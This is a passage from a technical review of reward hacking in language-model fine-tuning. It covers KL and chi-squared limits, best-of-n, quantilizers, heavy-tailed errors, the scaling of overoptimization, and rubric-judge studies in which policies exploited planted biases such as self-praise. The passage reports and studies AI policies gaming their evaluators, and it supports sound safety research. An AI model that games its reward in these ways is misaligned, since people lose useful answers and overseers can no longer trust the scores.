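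| $\beta$ | Divergence (nats) | Share of the rare class | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.01% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2.5 | 0.18 | 0.25% | 0.85 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 1.7% | 1.32 | 0.32 |
| 1.5 | 3.64 | 28% | 6.63 | −2.36 |
| 1 | 13.7 | 99.4% | 19.9 | −9.94 |

The true value peaks when the policy has hardly moved, then collapses while the score keeps rising. But these are the averages at the exact optimum. A training run that never samples an output from the rare class gets no signal to favour it, so it could run at $\beta = 1$ and reach a true value of about 1.

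A KL penalty protects fairly well against a particular string of gibberish that the reference policy would almost never produce, but rather poorly against a bad habit that the reference policy already has. Kwa and colleagues searched for a token sequence that a reward model would score highly, and the chatbot they used as a reference policy gave the best one a probability of about $e^{-1340}$. A policy that produced that sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the reference policy. But the divergence depends on the total probability of all the outputs that share the exploited feature, and many features are common. If the reference policy flatters the user in one answer in a hundred, a policy can flatter in half its answers with a divergence of 1.6 nats.

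A further problem arises when the reference policy has learned to imitate people. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) use algorithmic information theory to prove that a KL limit to a Bayesian model of a trusted policy does not reliably control an advanced agent. The intuition is that a careful predictor gives a little probability to behaviour it cannot rule out, and that little can be enough for an optimizer to exploit. They accept that current systems are too weak to show this failure exactly, but when they fine-tuned a language model by reinforcement learning, they found evidence that the result is plausibly relevant in practice. They propose replacing the principle in their title with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

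### Limits on each output: best-of-n and quantilizers

Best-of-n has a much stricter limit built in. It can return an output only if at least one of the $n$ draws produced it, and the chance of that is at most $n$ times the chance on a single draw. Beirami and colleagues give the exact probability, assuming that no two outputs have the same score. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that one draw scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. The best of $n$ draws is $y$ when all of them score no higher than $y$ but not all of them score lower:

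$$\pi^{(n)}(y) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$$

The difference $F(y) - F^-(y)$ is $\pi_0(y)$, and for two numbers between 0 and 1,

$$a^n - b^n = (a-b)\big(a^{n-1} + a^{n-2}b + \dots + b^{n-1}\big) \le n(a-b)$$

so $\pi^{(n)}(y) \le n\,\pi_0(y)$. Best-of-1000 can make a one-in-a-billion output at most a one-in-a-million output. To produce it 1% of the time, a developer would have to draw about ten million outputs for every prompt.

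Beirami and colleagues also prove that the divergence of best-of-n is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, a formula that earlier papers had treated as exact. It is nearly exact when every output is very improbable, but otherwise it can be far too high. With two equally likely outputs, for example, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, however large $n$ becomes.

The formula lets us compare the two limits at a similar amount of drift. It gives 0.19 nats for best-of-2, which would produce the one-in-a-billion output at most once in 500 million answers. The policy that drifted 0.15 nats produces it once in a hundred. In the worked example, best-of-1000 is 5.9 nats from the reference policy, and its choices have an average true value of 2.28. The penalized optimum is only 3.6 nats away, but its average true value is −2.36. The size of the divergence is therefore a poor guide to safety without knowing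 which outputs the policy made more likely.

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, proposed a method designed around this kind of limit. A $q$-quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$ of a reference distribution, such as the actions a person might take. Choosing from the top fraction $q$ multiplies the probability of each eligible action by $1/q$ and sets the rest to zero, so no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely. Let $c(a) \ge 0$ be the harm from action $a$, which the designer may know nothing about. Then

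$$\sum_a P(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,c(a)$$

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announces Taylor's work, gives the example of a 0.1-quantilizer, whose expected cost is at most 10 times that of following the reference distribution. By the same derivation, the expected cost of best-of-$n$ is at most $n$ times that of following the reference distribution.

Taylor also showed that no other strategy with this guarantee achieves more expected utility. If a strategy made one action more than $1/q$ times as likely, the guarantee would fail when all the harm came from that action. Every qualifying strategy must therefore keep each action within this limit, and expected utility is highest when the highest-ranked actions get as much probability as the limit allows. With normally distributed scores, the top 0.1% averages 3.37 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.24 for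 best-of-1000, although both can make an action at most 1,000 times as likely. The limit for best-of-n also loosens as a developer draws more samples, while a quantilizer's $q$ stays where the developer set it.

The guarantee has gaps:

- It is relative. If the reference policy causes a disaster once in a million decisions, a 0.001-quantilizer might cause one in a thousand.
- It applies to one decision at a time. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If a 0.1-quantilizer makes ten independent choices, a particular sequence of ten can become up to $10^{10}$ times as likely, and a disaster might need exactly that sequence. For a chatbot, this means quantilizing over whole answers and not over tokens.
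- It assumes that the hidden part of the reward is only ever a loss. The post *When to use quantilization* works through the alternatives. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, large gains may cancel large losses under the reference policy, and a quantilizer may keep the losses and drop the gains. Only pure imitation then has a guarantee. If hidden losses have a known maximum, simply picking the best action may be preferable.

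The post expresses doubt that anyone knows which of these assumptions fits real tasks, and leaves the question to future experiments. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives a polynomial-time algorithm for computing a quantilal policy in problems with many steps, so doing so is not qualitatively harder than ordinary optimization.

Another objection is that the limit reduces performance too much. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses agents that optimize less strongly, citing Taylor's work, and expects them to lose too much performance to be worthwhile, because the restriction applies equally to good plans and bad ones. In the normal example above, which is an easy case, raising the limit from 1,000 to a million increases the best-of-n score only from 3.24 to 4.86 standard deviations. The loss would be far larger on hard tasks, where the reference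 policy almost never succeeds.

### When the errors have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues ask whether any KL limit, however strict, can guarantee a good result. Their answer depends on how quickly very large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential, or formally if

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} e^{st}\,\Pr(X > t) = \infty \quad \text{for every } s > 0$$

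Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed. Power laws, which describe many financial returns, are heavy-tailed.

The proof raises the total probability of the outputs that score above some threshold $t$ to $c/t$. These outputs score more than $t$, so the average score rises by at least about $c$ when $t$ is large. The divergence is at most about $(c/t)\log\big(1/\Pr(X>t)\big)$. With heavy tails the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence goes to zero. A policy can therefore gain any amount of average score with arbitrarily little divergence. The table sets $c = 1$, so the average score rises by at least about one point in every row.

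| Threshold $t$ | Share of outputs above it | Nats, if $\Pr(X>t) = t^{-3}$ | Nats, if $\Pr(X>t) = e^{-t}$ | Nats, standard normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.082 | 0.94 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.013 | 0.99 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.0017 | 1.00 | 5,000 |

If scores follow a power law, the number of nats needed per unit of score falls as outputs get rarer and more extreme. With an exponential distribution it settles at 1, and with a normal distribution it grows until extreme outputs are impractical to reach.

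Suppose the score is the true value plus an error, where the true value is light-tailed and the error is heavy-tailed enough to make the score heavy-tailed too. As the divergence approaches zero, some policies have an average score that goes to infinity, while their average true value approaches something no higher than the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The name overstates the result, because the small divergence keeps the true value near where it started, so the optimization just fails to improve it.

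Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true value and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the penalized optimum grows without limit as $\beta$ shrinks. They obtain a similar split for a policy that keeps only outputs above a score threshold, so the problem is not specific to KL.

The heavy-tailed theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that a run with a fixed $\beta$ would more likely drift a long way, and might improve the true value in the process. They worry more about the common practice of holding the divergence near a target. A policy might be able to adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the evaluator and how extreme each exploit is. With the divergence fixed, more extreme exploits raise the average score, and once they supply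 most of it, lowering the quality of ordinary answers barely reduces it. Capping the reward would prevent this, but it can distort the goal in other ways. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. Pythia's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the chatbot's texts looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. A gradient-guided search for high-scoring sequences then found one that the chatbot would write with probability $e^{-1340}$. It scored 2.24, while the chatbot's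 own texts averaged 0.33. Producing it 1% of the time would therefore raise the average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chatbot.

These results suggest light tails, but they cover only the start of the tail. A kind of output that appears once in a million samples has a 1.6% chance of appearing in 16,000. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they could not search all of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences, and that the tail of the score is only indirect evidence about the tail of the error. Zhang and colleagues found high-scoring gibberish with the KL penalty off, which shows how much sampling can miss.

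Light-tailed error is also not enough to ensure that more optimization keeps helping if the error depends on the true value. Kwa and colleagues suspect this is why Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall under optimization even though reward models look light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true value is standard normal and the evaluator is unbiased at every true value, but its errors are large for outputs with a true value between −1 and 1 and zero for all others. The highest scores then go almost entirely to outputs in that range with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues say the average true value of outputs scoring above a threshold approaches 0 as the threshold rises. By my calculation it approaches 1, because a higher true value within that range still helps an output reach the threshold. With either limit, more optimization eventually stops raising the average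 true value.

### A chi-squared limit on states and actions

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so a ratio of ten million counts as only 16. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - 1\right]$$

Raising an output's probability from one in a billion to 1% produces a KL divergence of 0.15 nats and a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000. If a developer holds the chi-squared divergence to 1, that output's probability can rise to at most about one in 30,000.

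Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a guarantee from this divergence. They call a proxy $r$-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is $r > 0$ on the states and actions that the reference policy visits. They say that reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the reference policy, and write $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ for the changes in their averages. Then

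$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

The bound follows from splitting the proxy into $r$ times the true reward plus an uncorrelated remainder with standard deviation $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can raise the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Any proxy gain beyond what the remainder can contribute must come from the true reward.

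In the worked example, $r$ is about 0.71. For best-of-4, the bound guarantees a gain in true value of at least 0.32, and the actual gain is 0.73. Beyond best-of-12 the bound no longer guarantees any gain, although the true value keeps improving well past that point. The theorem is conservative, and using it requires some measurements of the true reward to estimate $r$.

Laidlaw and colleagues make a second change, which matters more for agents than for chatbots. They compare the occupancy measures of the learned and reference policies, which record how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there. The usual KL penalty compares the actions that the policies take in a given state, but small differences in action can add up. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, a policy that often gave slightly less insulin stayed close to the reference policy in its actions but moved the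 patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the divergence between occupancy measures by training another network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart.

They tested the limits in five settings. In four of them, average true rewards came out as follows (higher is better):

| Setting | Reference policy | No limit | KL limit on actions | Chi-squared limit on states and actions |
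|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot training | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Without any limit, the traffic policy stopped cars on the on-ramps so that highway traffic moved faster. Limiting states as well as actions made a large difference for glucose control, but the two limits are the same for a chatbot that writes one answer, since there is only one step. The evidence for chi-squared over KL is weaker. In the pandemic simulator, a KL limit on visited states did best, at −10.24. In chatbot training, chi-squared and KL differed by 0.13, while the KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27. The chatbot's "true" reward was also a reward model, only larger, and the table reports results at the best penalty strength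 for each method, which would be harder to find without access to the true reward.

Kwa and colleagues point out that their heavy-tail result also applies to KL limits on visited states, so switching to visited states does not fix the weakness of the logarithm. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition of a correlated proxy.

### Weights, selection and prompts

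Developers can also keep the weights fixed and revise the prompt until an evaluator scores the outputs higher. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares this with training and best-of-n selection, using mathematics and a small numerical example but no new language-model experiments. It also describes an earlier case in which a revised prompt adopted vocabulary that the judge scored highly. The share of outputs passing the judge's check on their stated reasons rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

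The three methods have different natural limits, and only some of these limit the output distribution:

| Method | What the developer limits | Limit on average drift | Limit on any one output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with a KL penalty | Divergence, through $\beta$ or a target | Yes, if training holds the target | Only a loose one |
| Best-of-n | Number of draws | At most $\log n - (n-1)/n$ nats | $n$ times its starting probability |
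| Quantilizer | Fraction $q$ | At most $\log(1/q)$ nats | $1/q$ times its starting probability |
| Prompt revision | Length or number of edits | None | None |

A limit on edits is easy to check, and a person can read what changed, but it does not bound how far the model's outputs diverge. A one-line instruction can alter a model's behaviour substantially, and a long addition may have little effect, so the developer has to measure the change in outputs directly.

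Wahi shows that, for any of the methods, limiting the divergence also limits how much the average error can grow. If the evaluator's error always lies within a range of width $M$, the average error can grow by at most $M\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$. For 0.15 nats this is $0.27M$, which is loose, since moving 1% of the probability can change the average by only $0.01M$. The bound still holds, and it is consistent with the heavy-tail theorem, which requires errors with no useful maximum.

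Combining methods weakens the limits. If a developer optimizes a prompt and then takes the best of 100 answers, the 100-fold limit applies relative to the model with its new prompt. If that prompt already made a bad answer 1,000 times more common, selection could make it 100,000 times more common than it was at the start. Wahi adds that KL divergences do not simply add up across such steps, so bounds on the separate steps do not give a bound for the whole pipeline.

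All of these limits assume that the evaluator's worst errors are rare under the reference policy. In one version of Wahi's numerical example, the reference policy gives a worthless output half the time, and the evaluator scores it 0.9 out of 1. The average true reward falls from 0.31 to 0.04 under a tightly restricted family of changes, meant as a stand-in for prompt revision. Best-of-n also gets worse as $n$ grows. Always giving the worthless output requires only doubling its probability, or 0.69 nats, and a limit strict enough to prevent this would also remove nearly all the benefit of optimizing.

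## How far true quality falls as the proxy score rises

The worked examples so far used invented distributions, and Zhang and colleagues found their gibberish by searching for it. Most developers train a policy in the ordinary way, without trying to attack their own reward model, and hope that quality rises with the score. Checking this requires measuring gold reward throughout training.

In 2022 Gao and colleagues wrote that researchers had often observed overoptimization but had not measured it carefully because human labels cost too much. Their prompts, which covered a broad mix of written instructions, came from InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. The policies were GPT-3 models, mostly with 1.2 billion parameters, already trained on human demonstrations. The gold model described earlier was InstructGPT's own reward model, and its labels always favored the answer with the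 higher gold score. The researchers optimized against a smaller proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with both models. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averages zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

### Two fitted curves

With both methods, gold reward rises, peaks and then falls while the proxy reward keeps climbing. Let $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold scores fit

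$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the method and the reward model. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty coefficient in the previous section.) Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first and $\beta$ how soon the decline takes over.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-n, $\alpha - 2\beta d = 0$, so gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ with a height of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. One caption in the paper mistakenly gives the distance, $\alpha/2\beta$, as the maximum score. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta = 0$, so the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ with a height of $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Best-of-n falls back to the quality of the starting policy at twice its peak distance, which is four times the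 divergence at the peak. Reinforcement learning does so at $e$ times its peak distance, or about 7.4 times the divergence.

Gao and colleagues plot their coefficients without printing the values, so the numbers here are illustrative. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.12$, true quality under best-of-n peaks at $d = 2.5$, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 draws per prompt. With $\alpha = 0.33$ and $\beta = 0.11$, true quality under reinforcement learning peaks at $d = e^2 \approx 7.4$, or 55 nats.

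| Divergence (nats) | Draws for best-of-n | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 16 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| 5.9 | 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 10.0 | 60,000 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| 55 | about $10^{24}$ | out of reach | 0.81 |
| 218 | about $10^{95}$ | out of reach | 0.50 |

The example reproduces the paper's findings that reinforcement learning needs far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement and that it peaks higher. Best-of-n searches only near the starting policy. Each reinforcement learning update builds on the last one, and without a penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the amount of optimization across methods. The two methods look much more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward.

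Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to 1,000 draws, and its predictions held when they extended the experiment to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it probably fails for very small changes. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, so the curves predict true quality but not how far a developer's own score will overstate it.

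### What moves the peak

Larger reward models withstood optimization better. When Gao and colleagues varied only the reward model's size, keeping the policy and data fixed, $\beta$ fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the size. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly changed. Small reductions in $\beta$ matter a lot because it appears in an exponent. In the example, lowering it from 0.11 to 0.10 raises the peak from 0.81 to 1.00 and moves it from 55 nats to 99.

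Gao and colleagues attribute the decline, and therefore most of $\beta$, to extremal Goodhart, in which the policy leaves the region the reward model was trained on. Regressional Goodhart shows up earlier, as the difference between the initial slopes of the proxy and gold curves.

More data also helped, but only past about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. Averaged over sizes, the loss was 0.686 after training on 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after training on the same 2,000 four times, and 0.655 after training on 8,000 different ones. The researchers also found weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimization equally well, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on.

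Gao and colleagues found that the size of the policy made little difference to overoptimization, though they compared only two sizes. The policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but gold reward peaked at nearly the same divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold was almost the same. If a more capable policy were better at finding the evaluator's errors, the larger policy's gold reward should have peaked at a smaller divergence.

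The KL penalty had little effect beyond stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues varied its strength and found that gold reward depended only on how far the policy had diverged from its starting point. At any given divergence, the penalized runs had higher proxy scores but no higher gold reward, so a developer tracking the proxy would have seen a false improvement. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings, but it fits the earlier argument that a limit on average divergence is weak.

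The same formula estimates what a developer might gain by collecting new labels along the way. Suppose training has $k$ stages, each covering a distance $d/k$, and the developer fits a new reward model before each stage. If every stage follows the same curve from its own starting point, the total is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = R_{\text{RL}}(d) + \beta d \log k$$

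In the example, four stages would add 1.13 to the peak of 0.81, assuming that the coefficients stay constant and distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test this, and they expect the formula to fail when the stages become too short.

### Judges that grade against a rubric

The reward model in these experiments produced a single number. By 2026 a common method for open-ended tasks was to give an LLM judge a rubric, such as "lists at least three symptoms" or "uses clear language". The judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion $k$, recorded as $s_k = 1$ or $0$, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

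$$R(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, s_k(x,y)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

A person can read a rubric, which is an advantage over a single opaque score. But the judge is still a learned evaluator, and the rubric may omit things that matter.

Three studies measured what happens when a policy trains on such a reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., May 2026) compared a weak and a strong training judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao et al., June 2026) gave a judge known biases. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., August 2026) tested a way to slow the decline.

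| Study | Policy | Training judge | Gold measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, one setting repeated at 14 and 32 billion | GPT-4o-mini (weak) or GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Three judges: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3 with 4 billion | Qwen3.5-27B plus a bonus for a planted preference | The same judge's score without the bonus |
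| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

All three groups used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to the same prompt and makes the above-average ones more likely. They trained open models of modest size, so it is unclear whether the largest commercial training runs follow the same curves.

### How far the gold score fell

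Yang and colleagues trained on medical and science prompts and tested on different ones. Every 20 steps, they had both judges grade the same answers. The medical test was HealthBench-Hard, which has 1,000 prompts with rubrics written by physicians. For the 8-billion-parameter policy, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score, the proxy, rose to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to 44 points, mostly because the proxy score rose, since the gold score fell only about 3 points.

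The result was much worse on the science test, ResearchQA, which is a set of scholarly questions. A policy of the same size reached a gold score of 67.5% near step 200, then lost about 22 points by step 600. Both runs scored above 94% on the training rubrics late in training, so they were successful if judged by training reward alone.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured the error more directly. Every 25 updates, they listed the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit and calculated the weighted share that all three reference judges rejected. Under the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. According to the reference judges, then, most of the new credit late in training was undeserved. Repeating the medical run with the two larger policies gave nearly the same rise.

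With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend, and the panel's reward kept pace with the training judge's. With the weak judge, the panel's reward improved a little and then levelled off.

The medical policy trained with the weak judge also improved and then declined on an outside test of 1,000 ordinary HealthBench prompts, graded by another model (GPT-4.1). Its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The paper says the policy lost 25% of its gain, but its own table gives about 19%. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to it. The better judge therefore raised the peak and prevented most of the decline, much as larger reward models did in 2022.

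### Which errors the policies found

These policies still wrote intelligible answers. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe the logical fault in each of 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, then had a smaller model sort the descriptions into types. In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 34.6%, the judge inferred something the answer never stated, and in 29.4% it accepted a related topic in place of the exact claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. Training seems to have produced more of the mistakes these judges already made, without uncovering new kinds.

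That leaves the question of which mistakes a policy reaches first. Wang and colleagues model the judge's score as

$$J(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \varepsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the true quality, $B$ is the combined effect of the judge's systematic biases, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. This is the earlier split of the proxy into gold reward and error, with the error now divided into bias and noise. Reward hacking means the average of $B$ rises during training while the average of $r_{\text{true}}$ stays level or falls.

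Nobody can observe either term with a real judge, so Wang and colleagues built a case where both could be observed. One judge graded answers against the rubric, and a second checked for a planted feature, such as particular words, blessing phrases, a fixed layout or praise for the answer itself. The policy received the first judge's score, plus 0.5 if the feature was present. They defined the start of hacking as the first step at which the two scores had clearly separated and the feature was common among top-scoring answers.

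Hacking appeared in six of eight runs, and some policies took far longer than others to start. To find out why, the researchers calculated an odds ratio over the first 60 steps. This is the odds that a successful answer had the feature, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one did. A ratio below 1 means the feature was more common in unsuccessful answers.

| Training task | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
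|---|---|---|---|
| Medical answers | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical answers | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical answers | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Following instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Following instructions | Fixed layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each task, the lower the ratio, the later hacking began. There were only six runs, but the pattern makes sense. If good answers tend to contain a feature, training for quality also makes the feature more common, and the bonus then reinforces it. If the feature appears mostly in bad answers, the bonus has to outweigh the penalty for a bad answer. The earlier example with six features worked similarly.

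A policy can also find a shortcut without being able to use it reliably. When the researchers asked the untrained policy to produce each feature, it succeeded at least 95% of the time for three features but only 66% of the time for the fixed layout. In training, the layout's share of top-scoring answers took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. In the other five runs, the shortcut's share rose by at least 40% over the 100 steps after hacking began.

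Self-praise was the slowest shortcut to appear and did the most damage. On HealthBench, the untrained policy scored 42.8, and training without a planted bonus raised the score to 47.4. Training with a bonus for particular words raised it to only 44.4, and with a bonus for blessing phrases to only 43.2. With a bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1. Hacking did not appear in two runs, one with a bonus for blessing phrases in instruction following and the other with a bonus for a fixed layout in medical answers, but it might have with more training.

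### When the rubric leaves things out

Even a judge that applies a rubric correctly can reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues had the same three reference judges compare the medical policy trained under the strong judge with the untrained one. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when they did not.

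In the ratings without the rubric, which used a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The rubrics may have encouraged this. In a sample of them, criteria that require something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. It is much easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could be wrong, so a policy can earn credit by adding material. Mahmoud and colleagues call this link a correlation, since they did not rewrite the rubrics and train again.

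Their comparison without the rubric is also biased, in favour of the untrained policy's style, because the instructions told the judges to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long, partly wrong list below a short, accurate answer. That is a sensible standard for medical advice, but different instructions might have produced a smaller reversal. On HealthBench, where the rubrics penalize more errors, the loss in overall quality was 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 on the researchers' own prompts.

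### Stopping, detecting and dropping criteria

If quality peaks partway through training, a developer could stop there. The training score doesn't reveal when that is, because it was highest at or near the last checkpoint in all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs. They propose a signal that needs no judge at all. It starts by giving the policy the rubric and sampling answers, then compares how probable those answers are with and without the rubric in the prompt. The average difference per token is

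$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{o}\big[\,\ell(o \mid x) - \ell(o \mid x, \text{rubric})\,\big]$$

where $o$ is one of $N$ sampled answers and $\ell$ is its average log-probability per token. The value is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would have written with it. In all four runs, $\Delta$ peaked within 100 steps of the panel's reward.

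The signal works because the panel gives high scores to answers written with the rubric in view. These answers scored between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout the weak medical run, while the policy without the rubric never scored above 0.38. But the signal relies on the same rubric as the training reward, so it can't detect problems the rubric omits. Choosing the best stopping point also gains little here. In the medical runs with the weak judge, stopping at the peak training score lost between 0.45 and 1.81 points of panel reward out of 100, while stopping by the new signal lost at most 0.13.

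Wang and colleagues' detector is an LLM agent that reads the training logs without access to the clean score or the list of planted features. It compares early and late answers, guesses at a shortcut, and narrows down when it appeared. Over the six runs, its estimates were off by a total of 120 steps, compared with 198 for the best of several general-purpose coding agents. Two simpler monitors, which examined sampled steps separately, missed three of the six runs. Each run contained only one planted preference, while a real judge has many. The developer still has to fix the reward after the agent raises an alarm.

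As a remedy, Yang and colleagues propose rubric dropout, which removes a random share $f$ of the criteria at each training step, keeping at least three, and scores every answer to a prompt on the same remaining ones. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns nothing whenever that criterion is dropped. Suppose two answers are each 6 points ahead of the rest of their group, the first because of one criterion worth 6 points and the second because of six criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both keep an average lead of 3 points. The first answer's lead is either 0 or 6, with a standard deviation of 3, while the second's has a standard deviation of about 1.2. Yang and colleagues offer this kind of reasoning as an intuition and say they have not established that it explains their results.

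Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In the science run with 8 billion parameters, the gold score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half of the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Averaged over steps 400 to 600, the gold score with dropout was 7.0 points higher on ResearchQA and 2.0 points higher on HealthBench-Hard. Peak scores were about the same with and without dropout, so it mainly helps when developers train for too long. The benefit lasted when the researchers extended training to two passes through the data. Dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse medical result than dropping none, probably because too little of the rubric was left.

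The medical gains are hard to tell from chance. Yang and colleagues ran almost every setting once, but they ran the medical policy with 4 billion parameters twice with half of the criteria dropped, and it scored 26.2 and 23.1. A run without dropout scored 23.2, so the reported gain of 3.0 points depends on which dropout run one uses. The science result is more convincing because dropping 30% of the criteria at 8 billion parameters gave a similar gain of 6.4 points.

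Rubrics often contain overlapping criteria, which weakens dropout. If two criteria cover the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tried grouping similar criteria and dropping each group together. This scored between 0.8 and 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the comparisons they report. The largest of these gains again comes from the repeated medical setting, where ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher in the other pair of runs. They also tested the opposite approach, which puts more weight on criteria that separate a group's answers. It did worse than ordinary training, although their version left out some of the original method's smoothing.

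### What a stronger judge cannot show

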